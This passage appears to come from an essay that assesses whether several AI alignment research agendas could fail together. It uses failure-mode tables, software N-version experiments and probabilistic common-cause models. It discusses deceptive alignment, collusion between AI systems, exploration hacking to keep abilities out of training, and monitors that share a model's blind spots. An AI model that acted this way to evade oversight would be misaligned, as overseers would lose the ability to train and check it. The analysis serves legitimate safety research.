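### What the table shows

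In the table below, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode of the technique, and a question mark means that Dung and Mai consider this unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Extreme capabilities | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
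| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical rows, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion. These are the techniques that Dung and Mai describe as easy to implement. All three fit the way companies already build AI systems, which is to train a model on a lot of text and then adjust its behaviour. A company that used all three would gain little extra protection over using one, because five of the seven conditions threaten all three. One of these conditions, that judging is no easier than doing, also threatens debate, so the shared premise in the running example has a close counterpart among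 real techniques.

Every technique except Scientist AI depends on how alignment training generalizes. Dung and Mai expect Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, so developers may not want to use it. By their assessment, all seven techniques would be threatened at once if alignment training generalized dangerously and developers refused to accept this loss of capability, known as the safety tax.

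The paper's table does not always match its text. Dung and Mai write that iterated amplification may be prone to deceptive alignment and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. This conflict appears in both the preprint and the published version. The text is probably right about deceptive alignment, since Dung and Mai later name debate and Scientist AI as the only exceptions to that failure mode. If the text is right about both, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two. That would undermine their claim that iterated amplification and Scientist AI have the fewest, since representation engineering has only two.

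The text and the table also conflict in two smaller ways. The text calls extreme capabilities a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table has a question mark there. In their discussion, Dung and Mai write as though representation engineering were safe from dangerous generalization, although the table and their own description of the technique both list dangerous generalization as a failure mode. The second conflict matters because they think combining representation engineering with debate could be a large opportunity, if the two are compatible.

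### The minimal cut sets of debate and representation engineering

An assessor can derive minimal cut sets from a table of agendas and premises. The portfolio can fail only if each row has at least one "yes" condition that is true. To find the cut sets, the assessor lists every combination that takes one "yes" condition from each row, then discards any that contains a smaller combination.

Debate has five definite failure modes: extreme capabilities (C), collusion (K), emergent misalignment (M), judging being no easier than doing (J) and dangerous generalization (G). Representation engineering has two, deceptive alignment (D) and dangerous generalization (G). Both are therefore defeated when

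(C or K or M or J or G) and (D or G)

which simplifies to

G or [D and (C or K or M or J)]

This gives five minimal cut sets. Dangerous generalization is one by itself. Each of the other four pairs deceptive alignment with one other failure mode: extreme capabilities, collusion, emergent misalignment, or judging being no easier than doing. Deceptive alignment alone causes representation engineering to fail, but debate still works. If the doubtful safety tax on debate counts as a failure mode, it forms a sixth cut set with deceptive alignment.

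Dung and Mai conclude that combining debate with representation engineering "prevents almost all failure modes". That is true of single conditions, since only one of the seven defeats both techniques. But pairs of conditions matter too, especially when one makes the other more likely. A system that hides its goals from people may also be more inclined to collude with another system against them, so deceptive alignment and collusion could easily occur together.

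Dung and Mai's judgment that debate can withstand deceptive alignment is also open to doubt. They base it on mathematical results in which honest strategies succeed, and say that debate, "if successful", can uncover a deceptive system. This assumes part of what they need to show, because the question is whether debate succeeds when the systems are deceptive. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on training the debaters until they play close to their best strategies, which exploration hacking could prevent. A deceptively aligned system seems likely to engage in exploration hacking, since it would gain from keeping some of its abilities out of the training process. If deceptive alignment does defeat debate, it alone is enough to defeat both techniques.

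The same safety case proposes a way to handle dangerous generalization. Because Buhl and colleagues do not assume that a system that was honest in training will remain honest in new situations, they would have developers continue to train it while it is in use, and use it only where a few bad decisions can do little damage. If this works, dangerous generalization no longer causes debate to fail.

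| Assumption about debate | Conditions that defeat both techniques alone | Conditions that defeat both only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Dung and Mai's marks are correct | Dangerous generalization | Deceptive alignment with C, K, M or J |
| Deceptive alignment also defeats debate | Dangerous generalization; deceptive alignment | None |
| Deceptive alignment defeats debate, but continued training protects it from dangerous generalization | Deceptive alignment | Dangerous generalization with C, K, M or J |

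Changing two marks has swapped the positions of deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization. An assessor interested in this pair should therefore try to settle those two marks first and state which version of debate the row describes. Continued training also adds the premise that a few errors will do little harm. Buhl and colleagues think this is plausible for their research system, which runs in an isolated data centre that its developers regularly reset, but it would not hold everywhere.

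### What a mark means

In the running example, all three agendas are certain to fail if their shared premise is false, but Dung and Mai's definition requires only a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose that alignment training generalizes dangerously, and that debate and representation engineering then each fail with probability 0.3. The probability that both fail is 0.09 if the remaining causes of failure are independent, and 0.3 if those causes always occur together. The "cut sets" above therefore only make joint failure possible, whereas an engineer's cut set makes it certain.

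Each "yes" combines a fixed fact with the chance that remains once that fact is known. The assessor therefore needs both a credence that the condition holds and a separate probability that the technique fails if the condition holds.

However, some of the seven conditions can vary. Whether judging is easier than doing is the same for every project, and political action can't change it. But emergent misalignment occurs only if someone accidentally or deliberately creates the conditions for it, which may happen to one model and not another. Developers' willingness to accept a safety tax can also differ between companies and change over time, and Dung and Mai call for political action to increase it.

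Some columns also combine two different claims. "Extreme capabilities" covers both a very high level of capability and a sudden jump. RLHF fails at a high enough level, however gradually AI systems get there, because people can no longer rate the answers accurately. Dung and Mai think RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization could fail if there is a jump, because the supervising system could be too far behind the new one. Slow progress to a very high level might therefore make RLHF fail but not the other two, so the three don't share a premise even though they have the same mark.

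The column for dangerous generalization may also need splitting. Debate could fail because honesty learned in training does not carry over to other situations, while representation engineering could fail because the training teaches a system to hide its deception better instead of giving it up. One of these failures could happen without the other, in which case no single condition on Dung and Mai's list defeats both techniques. But they might have a common cause in how neural networks learn, and splitting the column would then make the pair look safer than it is.

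Conversely, two columns can describe much the same weakness. Dung and Mai mark RLHF as vulnerable to extreme capabilities because people cannot assess work far beyond their own skills, which is close to saying that judging is not easy enough. Anyone who ranks techniques by their number of failure modes may count this weakness twice.

A yes-or-no mark also hides differences of degree. Dung and Mai call collusion a "clear" failure mode of debate but only a "possible" one of weak-to-strong generalization. They add that good enough feedback might protect weak-to-strong generalization from deceptive alignment. All of these get the same mark in the table. An assessor could keep this information by writing a rough probability and a short reason in each cell.

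### Premises that nobody lists

The marks are the judgements of two researchers, who describe their analysis as highly exploratory and their list of failure modes as incomplete. Evidence from medicine suggests that expert lists can have large gaps. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested a method that engineers developed for finding failures in advance. A team maps a process step by step, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each possible failure. Two teams at English hospitals applied the method to the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin.

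The teams mapped the process well. A researcher who spent two weeks following pharmacists on the wards found the same main steps. Their list of failures was less complete. Of 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years, only 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported problem. A consultant who had not taken part also noticed that the teams had left out important failures in checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

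These are small numbers, and only three of the 56 outsiders the researchers approached sent comments. But the teams were listing failures in a process their hospitals carried out routinely, and Shebl and colleagues could check the list against a database of incidents. Nobody has such a database for AI systems that do not exist yet. The teams were better at describing the process than at thinking of failures, which is some reason to write out each agenda's argument before listing what could go wrong.

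Shebl and colleagues also criticize the scoring, in which teams rated each failure for severity, probability and ease of detection, then multiplied the three ratings. The ratings only put failures in order, so a severity of 8 is not twice a severity of 4, and the products have no clear meaning. Adding up marks in Dung and Mai's table has a similar problem. RLHF has five failure modes and representation engineering has two, but these counts don't measure how much more likely RLHF is to fail.

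Shebl and colleagues recommend that teams use sources beyond their own experience. For a table of research agendas, the assessor could ask supporters and critics of each agenda to fill in its row separately. Any mark they disagree on, as they might for debate and deceptive alignment, needs more work.

Even then, the most important column may be missing. *The solution to alignment is many not one* considers the objection that a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI might break every technique at once, however different their other weaknesses are. The essay replies that such a system would not know exactly which techniques people were using. But this is another premise, and it is doubtful for the system that Buhl and colleagues describe, because that system's work would include alignment research. If secrecy keeps the techniques from failing together, it needs its own column. Even with that column,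 the assessor should allow for premises that nobody has thought of.

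## Whether separate teams make bets independent

An assessor who suspects that the list of premises is incomplete may instead fund teams that work apart and assume that their bets are independent. Software engineers once relied on the same assumption and later tested it. In N-version programming, a method from the late 1970s, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. A computer runs every version on each input and accepts the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion.

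### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. The program decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking simulated radar reflections against fifteen conditions, such as whether they fit inside a circle of a given size. Each student worked alone and was told not to discuss the project. Every finished version had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each version, because a common set could have eliminated the faults that the versions shared.

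Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs. A version had to produce 241 results for each input, and it failed on that input if any result differed from that of a reference program, which had already passed several million tests. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

A coincident failure is an input on which two or more versions fail. Some would occur even among independent versions, so the experimenters had to work out how many to expect. If version i fails on an input with probability pᵢ, and the failures are independent, then

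P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

According to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 Shape of Code blog post, versions that failed independently at the observed rates would have produced about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. Under independence the standard deviation would be about 11, so the actual number was some 100 standard deviations above the expected one. Anything more than 2.33 standard deviations above it would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

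The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of these involved two or more versions. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested whether the angle between the points was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. All the common faults in the first analysis involved versions from both universities, so distance did not prevent them. When the experimenters asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

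*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), drawing on a later analysis of the faults, reports that when versions failed together, many of the faults responsible looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. The faults were connected by the calculation that a given input required, which different programs got wrong in different ways. Similarly, two research teams might give quite different reasons for giving up, although both had run into the same underlying difficulty.

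### The dispute over the result

The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. These critics blamed the result on what Avizienis called a "casual programming process". The student programmers in the experiment had followed no prescribed development method, and the critics thought 200 tests were far too few. They conjectured that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began.

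Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had shown this by experiment. Their versions had an average failure rate of 0.0007, compared with 0.27 in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA test inputs may have been unusually hard. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, applied after the students had done their own testing. Experience did not seem to help much either. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a version whose failures coincided with those of a student with none.

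The critics also pointed to a newer UCLA study of six programs in six languages. Its programmers had removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these was identical. That count does not establish independence, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and the published papers contained no test of independence. The study's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

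Knight and Leveson have the better argument on the statistical question, because their critics had no competing measurements of coincident failures. The critics were right that the experiment was small. The specification was six pages long and each program was a few hundred lines, and Knight and Leveson had warned in the original paper that the result might not extend to other programs.

NASA then sponsored an experiment with more programmers. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) describes how sixty programmers from four universities produced twenty versions of an aerospace application. Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, were both co-authors, and Knight and Leveson say the programmers used a method much like that of the newer UCLA study. Across 921,000 inputs, the versions again failed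 together too often for their failures to be independent.

Versions that fail together more often than independent ones would can still be worth having. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that when Knight and Leveson formed every possible group of three from their 27 programs and used the majority output, the groups failed on average about a tenth as often as single programs. Some groups still failed more often than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

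A test that finds no coincident failures does little to prove that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A test that lasts a year, or 8,760 hours, will most likely show no coincident failure. An engineer who then assumes that the versions are independent will estimate the risk of a coincident failure at about 3 in 100 million per hour, when it is really 1 in 100,000. Research agendas provide far fewer trials, so the absence of a joint failure so far is hardly evidence that two agendas are independent.

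### Why programs by separate teams fail together

It may seem that teams who never communicate could only fail together if they had something in common, such as the same textbook. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is not necessary. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Their model has three steps:

1. Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification. Let θ(x) be the proportion of them that fail on input x. This is the difficulty of x.
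2. Two teams that work separately are like two random draws from these programs. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)².
3. In use, nobody knows which input will come next. The probability that both programs fail is therefore the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each one turns up.

The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so

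P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Even very reliable programs can therefore be far from independent if their failures are spread unevenly over the inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example with only five possible inputs:

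| Input | Probability that it turns up | Proportion of programs that fail (θ) | Probability that two programs both fail (θ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.0045 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the inputs, a single program fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, both would fail with probability 0.0058², or about 0.00003. The true probability is the average of the last column, about 0.0037, which is 110 times higher.

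The first program's failure is evidence about the input, just as one head is evidence about whether a coin is fair or two-headed. Before the first program runs, the input is almost certainly number 1, which every program handles correctly. If the first program fails, the input can't be number 1, and there is a 96 per cent chance that it is number 3 or 4. The probability that the second program fails therefore rises from 0.0058 to about 0.64, although neither program affects the other.

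Shared difficulty also makes each additional version less valuable. In another example, Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs, with the failures concentrated on a small share of hard inputs. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, five versions would be enough if failures were independent, but seventeen are needed under their model.

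### When deliberately different methods help

Instead of hoping that teams will happen to work differently, a manager can make them use different methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this case in 1989. Each method now has its own difficulty function, because an input that is hard for teams using method A may be easy for teams using method B. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, the probability that a program from each method fails is then

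P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulty functions. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that half of all tasks are proofs and half are programs. Method A fails on a proof with probability 0.3 and on a program with probability 0.1, and method B has these probabilities reversed. Each method fails on a fifth of tasks overall. If two teams both use A, they fail together with probability (0.3² + 0.1²)/2, or 0.05. If one team uses A and the other uses B, the probability is (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3)/2, or 0.03. If the teams' failures were independent, it would be 0.04.

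Using different methods can also make joint failure more likely. If B fails on proofs with probability 0.2 and on programs with probability 0.6, the covariance is still negative, but A and B fail together with probability 0.06. Two teams both using A would fail together less often. So a second method is most useful when it has trouble with different inputs and is about as reliable overall as the first.

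Managers seldom know enough about two methods to tell how their difficulty functions are correlated. Littlewood and Miller calculated this correlation for two sets of real data. It was positive for the anti-missile experiment and negative only for a rather contrived experiment with planted errors.

Keeping teams apart can also make mistakes harder to find. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between software engineers and system engineers, who help each other find mistakes in the requirements. Similarly, research funders who keep teams from talking prevent them from copying each other's mistakes, but also from pointing out that a premise they share is doubtful.

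### Many programs by language models

Language models have made it easy to repeat the anti-missile experiment with deliberate variety. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models set up to write and test software by themselves. They combined 23 models with three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Across a million inputs, the programs would have had about 115 coincident failures if they had failed independently, but they had 429. Programs often failed together even when they were written in different languages or by different companies' agents.

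Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to especially hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson had used the same specification but attributed none of the common faults they found to ambiguity. One possible reason is that their students could ask questions by e-mail, and if a question revealed a flaw in the specification, everyone received the answer.

Voting helped in all three experiments, though by different amounts. The table gives average failure rates, with rounded figures for the two older experiments.

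| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million inputs, one program | Failures per million inputs, three programs voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 |
| Eckhardt and colleagues | 20 | 6,000 | 200 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 |

The last average combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. The published figures imply that the remaining groups failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than the average single program. Two or more programs failed together on only 429 inputs, so these groups must have failed on nearly the same inputs. Voting eliminated failures in most groups but gave almost no protection to a group in which two programs shared this weakness.

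### Shared difficulties and false premises

These experiments are a good reason not to infer that two research agendas are independent just because their teams have different staff, laboratories or employers. People who work apart often have difficulty with the same parts of a problem. Knight and Leveson recommended that software engineers, like hardware designers, look for common failure modes and change the designs to remove them, instead of relying on chance to make programs different. For research, this means comparing the agendas' assumptions.

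The tenfold excess of coincident failures in the anti-missile experiment can't serve as a beta factor for research. At least two versions failed on 1,255 inputs, and at most one failed on the other 998,745. An average over inputs is informative for someone who uses such programs, because they meet many inputs, some easy and some hard, whereas a research premise is settled once.

The experiment also did not test the closest equivalent of a false premise, a mistake in the specification. An earlier project had exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it before giving it to the students. The reference program was meant to do the same job as the students' programs. If the specification had described the wrong kind of missile, all 28 programs, including the reference program, could have given the same wrong answer, and the experimenters would have counted this as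 a success. Adding more teams would not have revealed the mistake, because each would have followed the same document.

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the distinction depends on whether θ is less than 1. Suppose judging is only slightly easier than doing, a shared difficulty that makes each agenda relying on human judges fail with probability 0.8. If the agendas have no other causes of failure in common, ten of them all fail with probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and twenty with probability of about 0.01. If judging is no easier than doing, the premise is false, θ equals 1, and all the agendas fail, whether there are ten or twenty.

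More attempts can therefore overcome a shared difficulty, even if it takes more of them than it would if they were independent. They help against a false premise only if at least one of them can succeed without relying on that premise.

### One model working on many agendas

If a single AI model worked on many agendas, it could become a shared cause of failure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, such as deception. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem, all running on Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8. They read the same literature survey, shared a forum and a leaderboard, and needed approval from a monitor that ran on the same model. The variety of their ideas declined only slightly, while their scores kept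 improving, and the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen. A lack of variety may therefore do little harm where good tests exist. It is more worrying for research whose results are hard to check, where *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of systematic errors that both humans and agents fail to spot. If one model carried out all three agendas of the running example, a blind spot in that model could ruin all three, and a monitor with the same blind spot would not detect the errors. An assessor should therefore list the model as a shared cause. Unlike a false premise, a funder can remove this cause by having a different model or a human team repeat the most important steps. But since the coding agents of different companies also failed together, a second model would be only a partial check.

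## Calculating the chance that every agenda fails

An assessor who has listed what the agendas share can treat a shared premise being false as what engineers call a common cause, a single event that makes every agenda fail. The remaining causes of failure are then independent, or close enough for a first calculation.

### One shared premise

Let q be the assessor's credence that the shared premise is false, and let f be the probability that an agenda fails for reasons of its own if the premise is true. With n agendas, there are two cases:

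- The premise is false, with probability q, and all n agendas fail.
- The premise is true, with probability 1 − q. The agendas then fail independently, so all n fail with probability fⁿ.

Since exactly one of these cases holds, the assessor weights each by its probability and adds:

P(all n fail) = q + (1 − q)fⁿ

In the running example q is 0.3 and f is 0.4, so a single agenda fails with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. All three fail with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4³, or about 0.345. An assessor who knew only that each agenda fails with probability 0.58, and assumed the agendas fail independently, would calculate 0.58³, or about 0.195.

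| Agendas | All fail, with the shared premise | All fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.580 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 0.412 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.345 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.307 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.004 |

The probability stays above q however many agendas the funder adds. Going from three agendas to ten lowers it by only 0.045, while someone who assumed independence would expect it to fall by 0.19. With ten agendas, that person would underestimate the risk of total failure by a factor of about 70.

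The floor at q exists only if a false premise is fatal. If it is merely a shared difficulty, which raises each agenda's failure probability to some value g below 1, and the agendas still fail independently given that it is false, the formula becomes

P(all n fail) = qgⁿ + (1 − q)fⁿ

With g = 0.8, the probability that every agenda fails is 0.198 for three agendas and 0.032 for ten. Ten agendas are still about 22 times as likely to all fail as ten independent agendas with the same individual failure probability.

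When the agendas share several premises and need them all, q is the credence that at least one premise is false. Suppose there are two such premises, with a credence of 0.3 that the first is false and 0.2 that the second is. If the premises are independent, q is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If the second can be false only when the first is, q is 0.3, and if they can't both be false, q is 0.5. Positive correlation between the premises lowers q here because the cases in which each is false overlap.

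### Uncertainty about a shared failure rate

Agendas can be correlated for an assessor even when no premise is fatal. Suppose two agendas fail independently, each with the same probability P, but the assessor doesn't know P. The probability that both fail is then the average of P² over the possible values. By the rule that Eckhardt and Lee used for programs, this is

E[P²] = E[P]² + Var(P)

where E stands for the average, weighted by the assessor's credences, and Var for the variance. If P is either 0.01 or 0.19, with equal credence, its average is 0.1, and assuming independence would give 0.1², or 0.01, for the joint failure. The correct figure is the average of 0.0001 and 0.0361, which is 0.0181. The difference, 0.0081, is the variance.

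Nuclear risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. Choi (2017) explains in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* that it arises because analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same data. If those data make one pump look too reliable, they make similar pumps look too reliable as well. Analysts who ignore the correlation will underestimate the average risk. Choi lists it separately from common-cause failure, since it can affect two pumps that share no physical cause of failure.

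The error from assuming independence grows with the number of components. Song and Kim (2023), in *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation*, measure it by the ratio of the correct joint probability, E[Pⁿ], to the one that assumes independence, E[P]ⁿ. Suppose an analyst is 95 per cent sure that a failure rate is less than five times its median, and describes this uncertainty with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Assuming independence then understates the probability of joint failure by a factor of 2.6 for two components and about 18 for three. If the analyst instead uses a gamma distribution, another common choice, with the same mean and variance, the factors are 2.6 and 11. The factor for two components depends only on the mean and variance, but for three or more it also depends on how much weight the analyst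 gives to very high rates, about which there is usually the least evidence.

The correction is small when many failures have been recorded. With a gamma distribution, the ratio for two components is 1 + 1/α, where α roughly equals the number of recorded failures. The 214 failures of emergency diesel generators mentioned above give a correction of about half a per cent. The same lecture by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists only 3 failures in 713 trials for explosive valves, which gives a correction of about a third, and research agendas seldom have even that much of a record.

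Choi reports that the correlation makes very little difference in many analyses of whole plants. The risk in those analyses comes from many sources, and each plant's own data reduce the dependence on shared estimates. Neither reason applies to three agendas, because the calculation is for the probability of one particular combination of failures and there are no local data.

Wilson and Hunt (2000) object that risk analysts misunderstand what counts as correlated data, and that the usual correction overstates the risk even when applied as intended. They consider it more realistic to assume that such data are uncorrelated. That assumption is most plausible when the distribution describes real differences between components. If each valve has its own failure rate and the analyst doesn't know which valves are bad, a high rate in one need not mean a high rate in the next. The assumption doesn't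 suit agendas that share a premise, because they all depend on the same fact.

The premise formula is a special case of the variance identity. In the running example, P is 1 with credence 0.3 and is 0.4 with credence 0.7. Its mean is 0.58 and its variance is 0.0756, so two agendas both fail with probability 0.58² + 0.0756 = 0.412, as in the table.

### What the result means

Eckhardt and Lee average over the inputs a program meets, whereas the assessor averages over possible states of the world. The same algebra applies to both because it requires only that the weights add up to 1. The weights can be frequencies or credences, and the cause they describe can occur by chance or have been present from the start.

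The results still lead to different expectations. In an example with 100 power plants, each plant has three very unreliable generators and its own fuel supply. On the day of a storm, each plant has a 0.3 probability of contaminated fuel, which stops all three generators. If the fuel is clean, each generator fails independently with probability 0.4. About 34 plants should lose all their generators, and the actual number will be between 25 and 44 about 95 per cent of the time.

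If 100 funders each have three agendas that rest on the premise of the running example, the expected number who lose all three is again about 34. The actual number will be about 6 if the premise is true and 100 if it is false. The 0.345 is a weighted average of the probabilities in those two cases, 0.064 and 1.

A test is also more useful in the second case. The other 99 managers learn nothing about their own fuel from a test at one plant. But a conclusive test of the premise would let every funder revise the chance that every agenda fails from 0.345 to 0.064 if the premise is true, or to 1 if it is false.

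The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that some risk analysts reject probability as a measure of ignorance and prefer other measures. An assessor with similar doubts can at least give a range for q. If q could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability that all three agendas fail is between 0.16 and 0.63. Varying f has less effect. With q at 0.3, raising f from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the result only from 0.32 to 0.39. For a portfolio like this one, an assessor with limited time should spend it examining the premise.

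### The beta factor as a credence

In the running example, an agenda fails with probability 0.58, of which 0.3 comes from the shared premise. The beta factor is therefore

β = q / (q + (1 − q)f) = 0.3/0.58 ≈ 0.52

The same fraction, β, is the credence the assessor should have that the premise is false after learning only that one agenda has failed. So β, which describes how often a generator failure comes from a shared cause, describes how strongly one agenda's failure should make the assessor doubt the other agendas.

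Engineers can apply one plant's beta factor to another because similar components have similar histories, and they can correct it as more failures occur. NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1* covers estimates that start from one general set of assumptions about common-cause failures and estimates that start from assumptions specific to one type of component. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) shows how quickly such an estimate can change. In its example, customers lose power if two redundant distribution lines both fail. The analysts first assume that at least 80 per cent of failures affect only one line, but they would halve that figure after one double failure and no single ones.

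A beta factor for agendas can't be carried over like this, because it depends on both q and f:

| Credence that the premise is false (q) | Other failures (f) | β | All three agendas fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.345 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.301 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.658 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.111 |

If the teams become more competent and f falls from 0.4 to 0.1, β rises from 0.52 to 0.81 even though the portfolio is safer. The premise accounts for a larger share of failures because there are fewer failures of other kinds. A portfolio with a high β isn't necessarily bad, and β may be low only because the agendas are likely to fail for other reasons.

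With β = 0.1, a common choice in engineering, and a failure probability of 0.58 for each agenda, the beta-factor model gives about 0.20 for the chance that all three agendas fail, instead of 0.345. The usual formula is wrong even with the right β. For two agendas, βQ + ((1 − β)Q)² gives 0.3 + 0.28², or 0.378, but the correct figure is 0.412. The formula squares all of (1 − q)f, including 1 − q, the probability that the premise is true, which should count only once because both agendas share the premise. For generators, where q is perhaps one in a thousand, the difference is too small to notice.

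### Agendas that rest on different premises

Suppose instead that the funder has two agendas, each with its own premise. The first is the critic agenda, which depends on judging being easier than doing. The second is to look for dangerous goals inside an AI system, which works only if such goals leave traces that people can recognise. The assessor assigns a probability of 0.3 to the first premise being false and 0.2 to the second being false. Even if its premise is true, each agenda fails with probability 0.4.

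The premises may be related, because recognising a trace is a kind of judging. The table compares the case where they are independent with the case where the second can be false only if the first is also false.

| State of the premises | Probability if independent | Probability if the second is false only when the first is | Both agendas then fail with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1 |
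| Only the first false | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| Only the second false | 0.14 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Both true | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

Multiplying each probability by the value in the last column and adding the results gives the chance that every agenda fails, which is 0.302 if the premises are independent and 0.352 if they are related in this way. Separate premises therefore protect the funder less than they appear to if they tend to be false together.

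An assessor who can't say how the premises are related can still calculate limits on the probability that both agendas fail. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues, 2022) uses a result by Fréchet for two events with probabilities a and b. Whatever their relation, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. In this example, the probability j that both premises are false is therefore between 0 and 0.2. The probability that both agendas fail is 0.28 + 0.36j, which is between 0.28 and 0.352.

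Applying Fréchet's limits directly to the agendas, which fail with probabilities 0.58 and 0.52, would give a much wider range for the probability that both fail, from 0.10 to 0.52. The narrower range comes from knowing that the agendas can affect each other's prospects only through their premises. The assessor gains this kind of knowledge by mapping premises beforehand.

Experts asked for a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, could easily give an impossible answer. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues show that for two events with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the coefficient can only be between about −0.33 and 0.76. Putting −1 into the standard formula gives a joint probability of −0.123. It is safer to ask, "If the first premise turned out to be false, how likely would the second be to be false too?" With the probabilities above, an answer of 0.2 means that the premises are independent,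 and 0.67 means that the second is false only when the first is.

They also distinguish two levels of dependence. Events can be correlated when their probabilities are known, and an assessor's uncertainties about those probabilities can also be correlated. A mistake about the second level can affect the result as much as a mistake about the first. An engineering example shows how the two levels combine. In it, one part fails by chance and another may never fail.

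### Two channels, one of which may be perfect

Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it has no faults, so it had to meet a target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) asked what an assessor can conclude about such a pair if the simpler system may be "perfect", meaning that no design fault will ever make it fail.

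Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then reason as follows:

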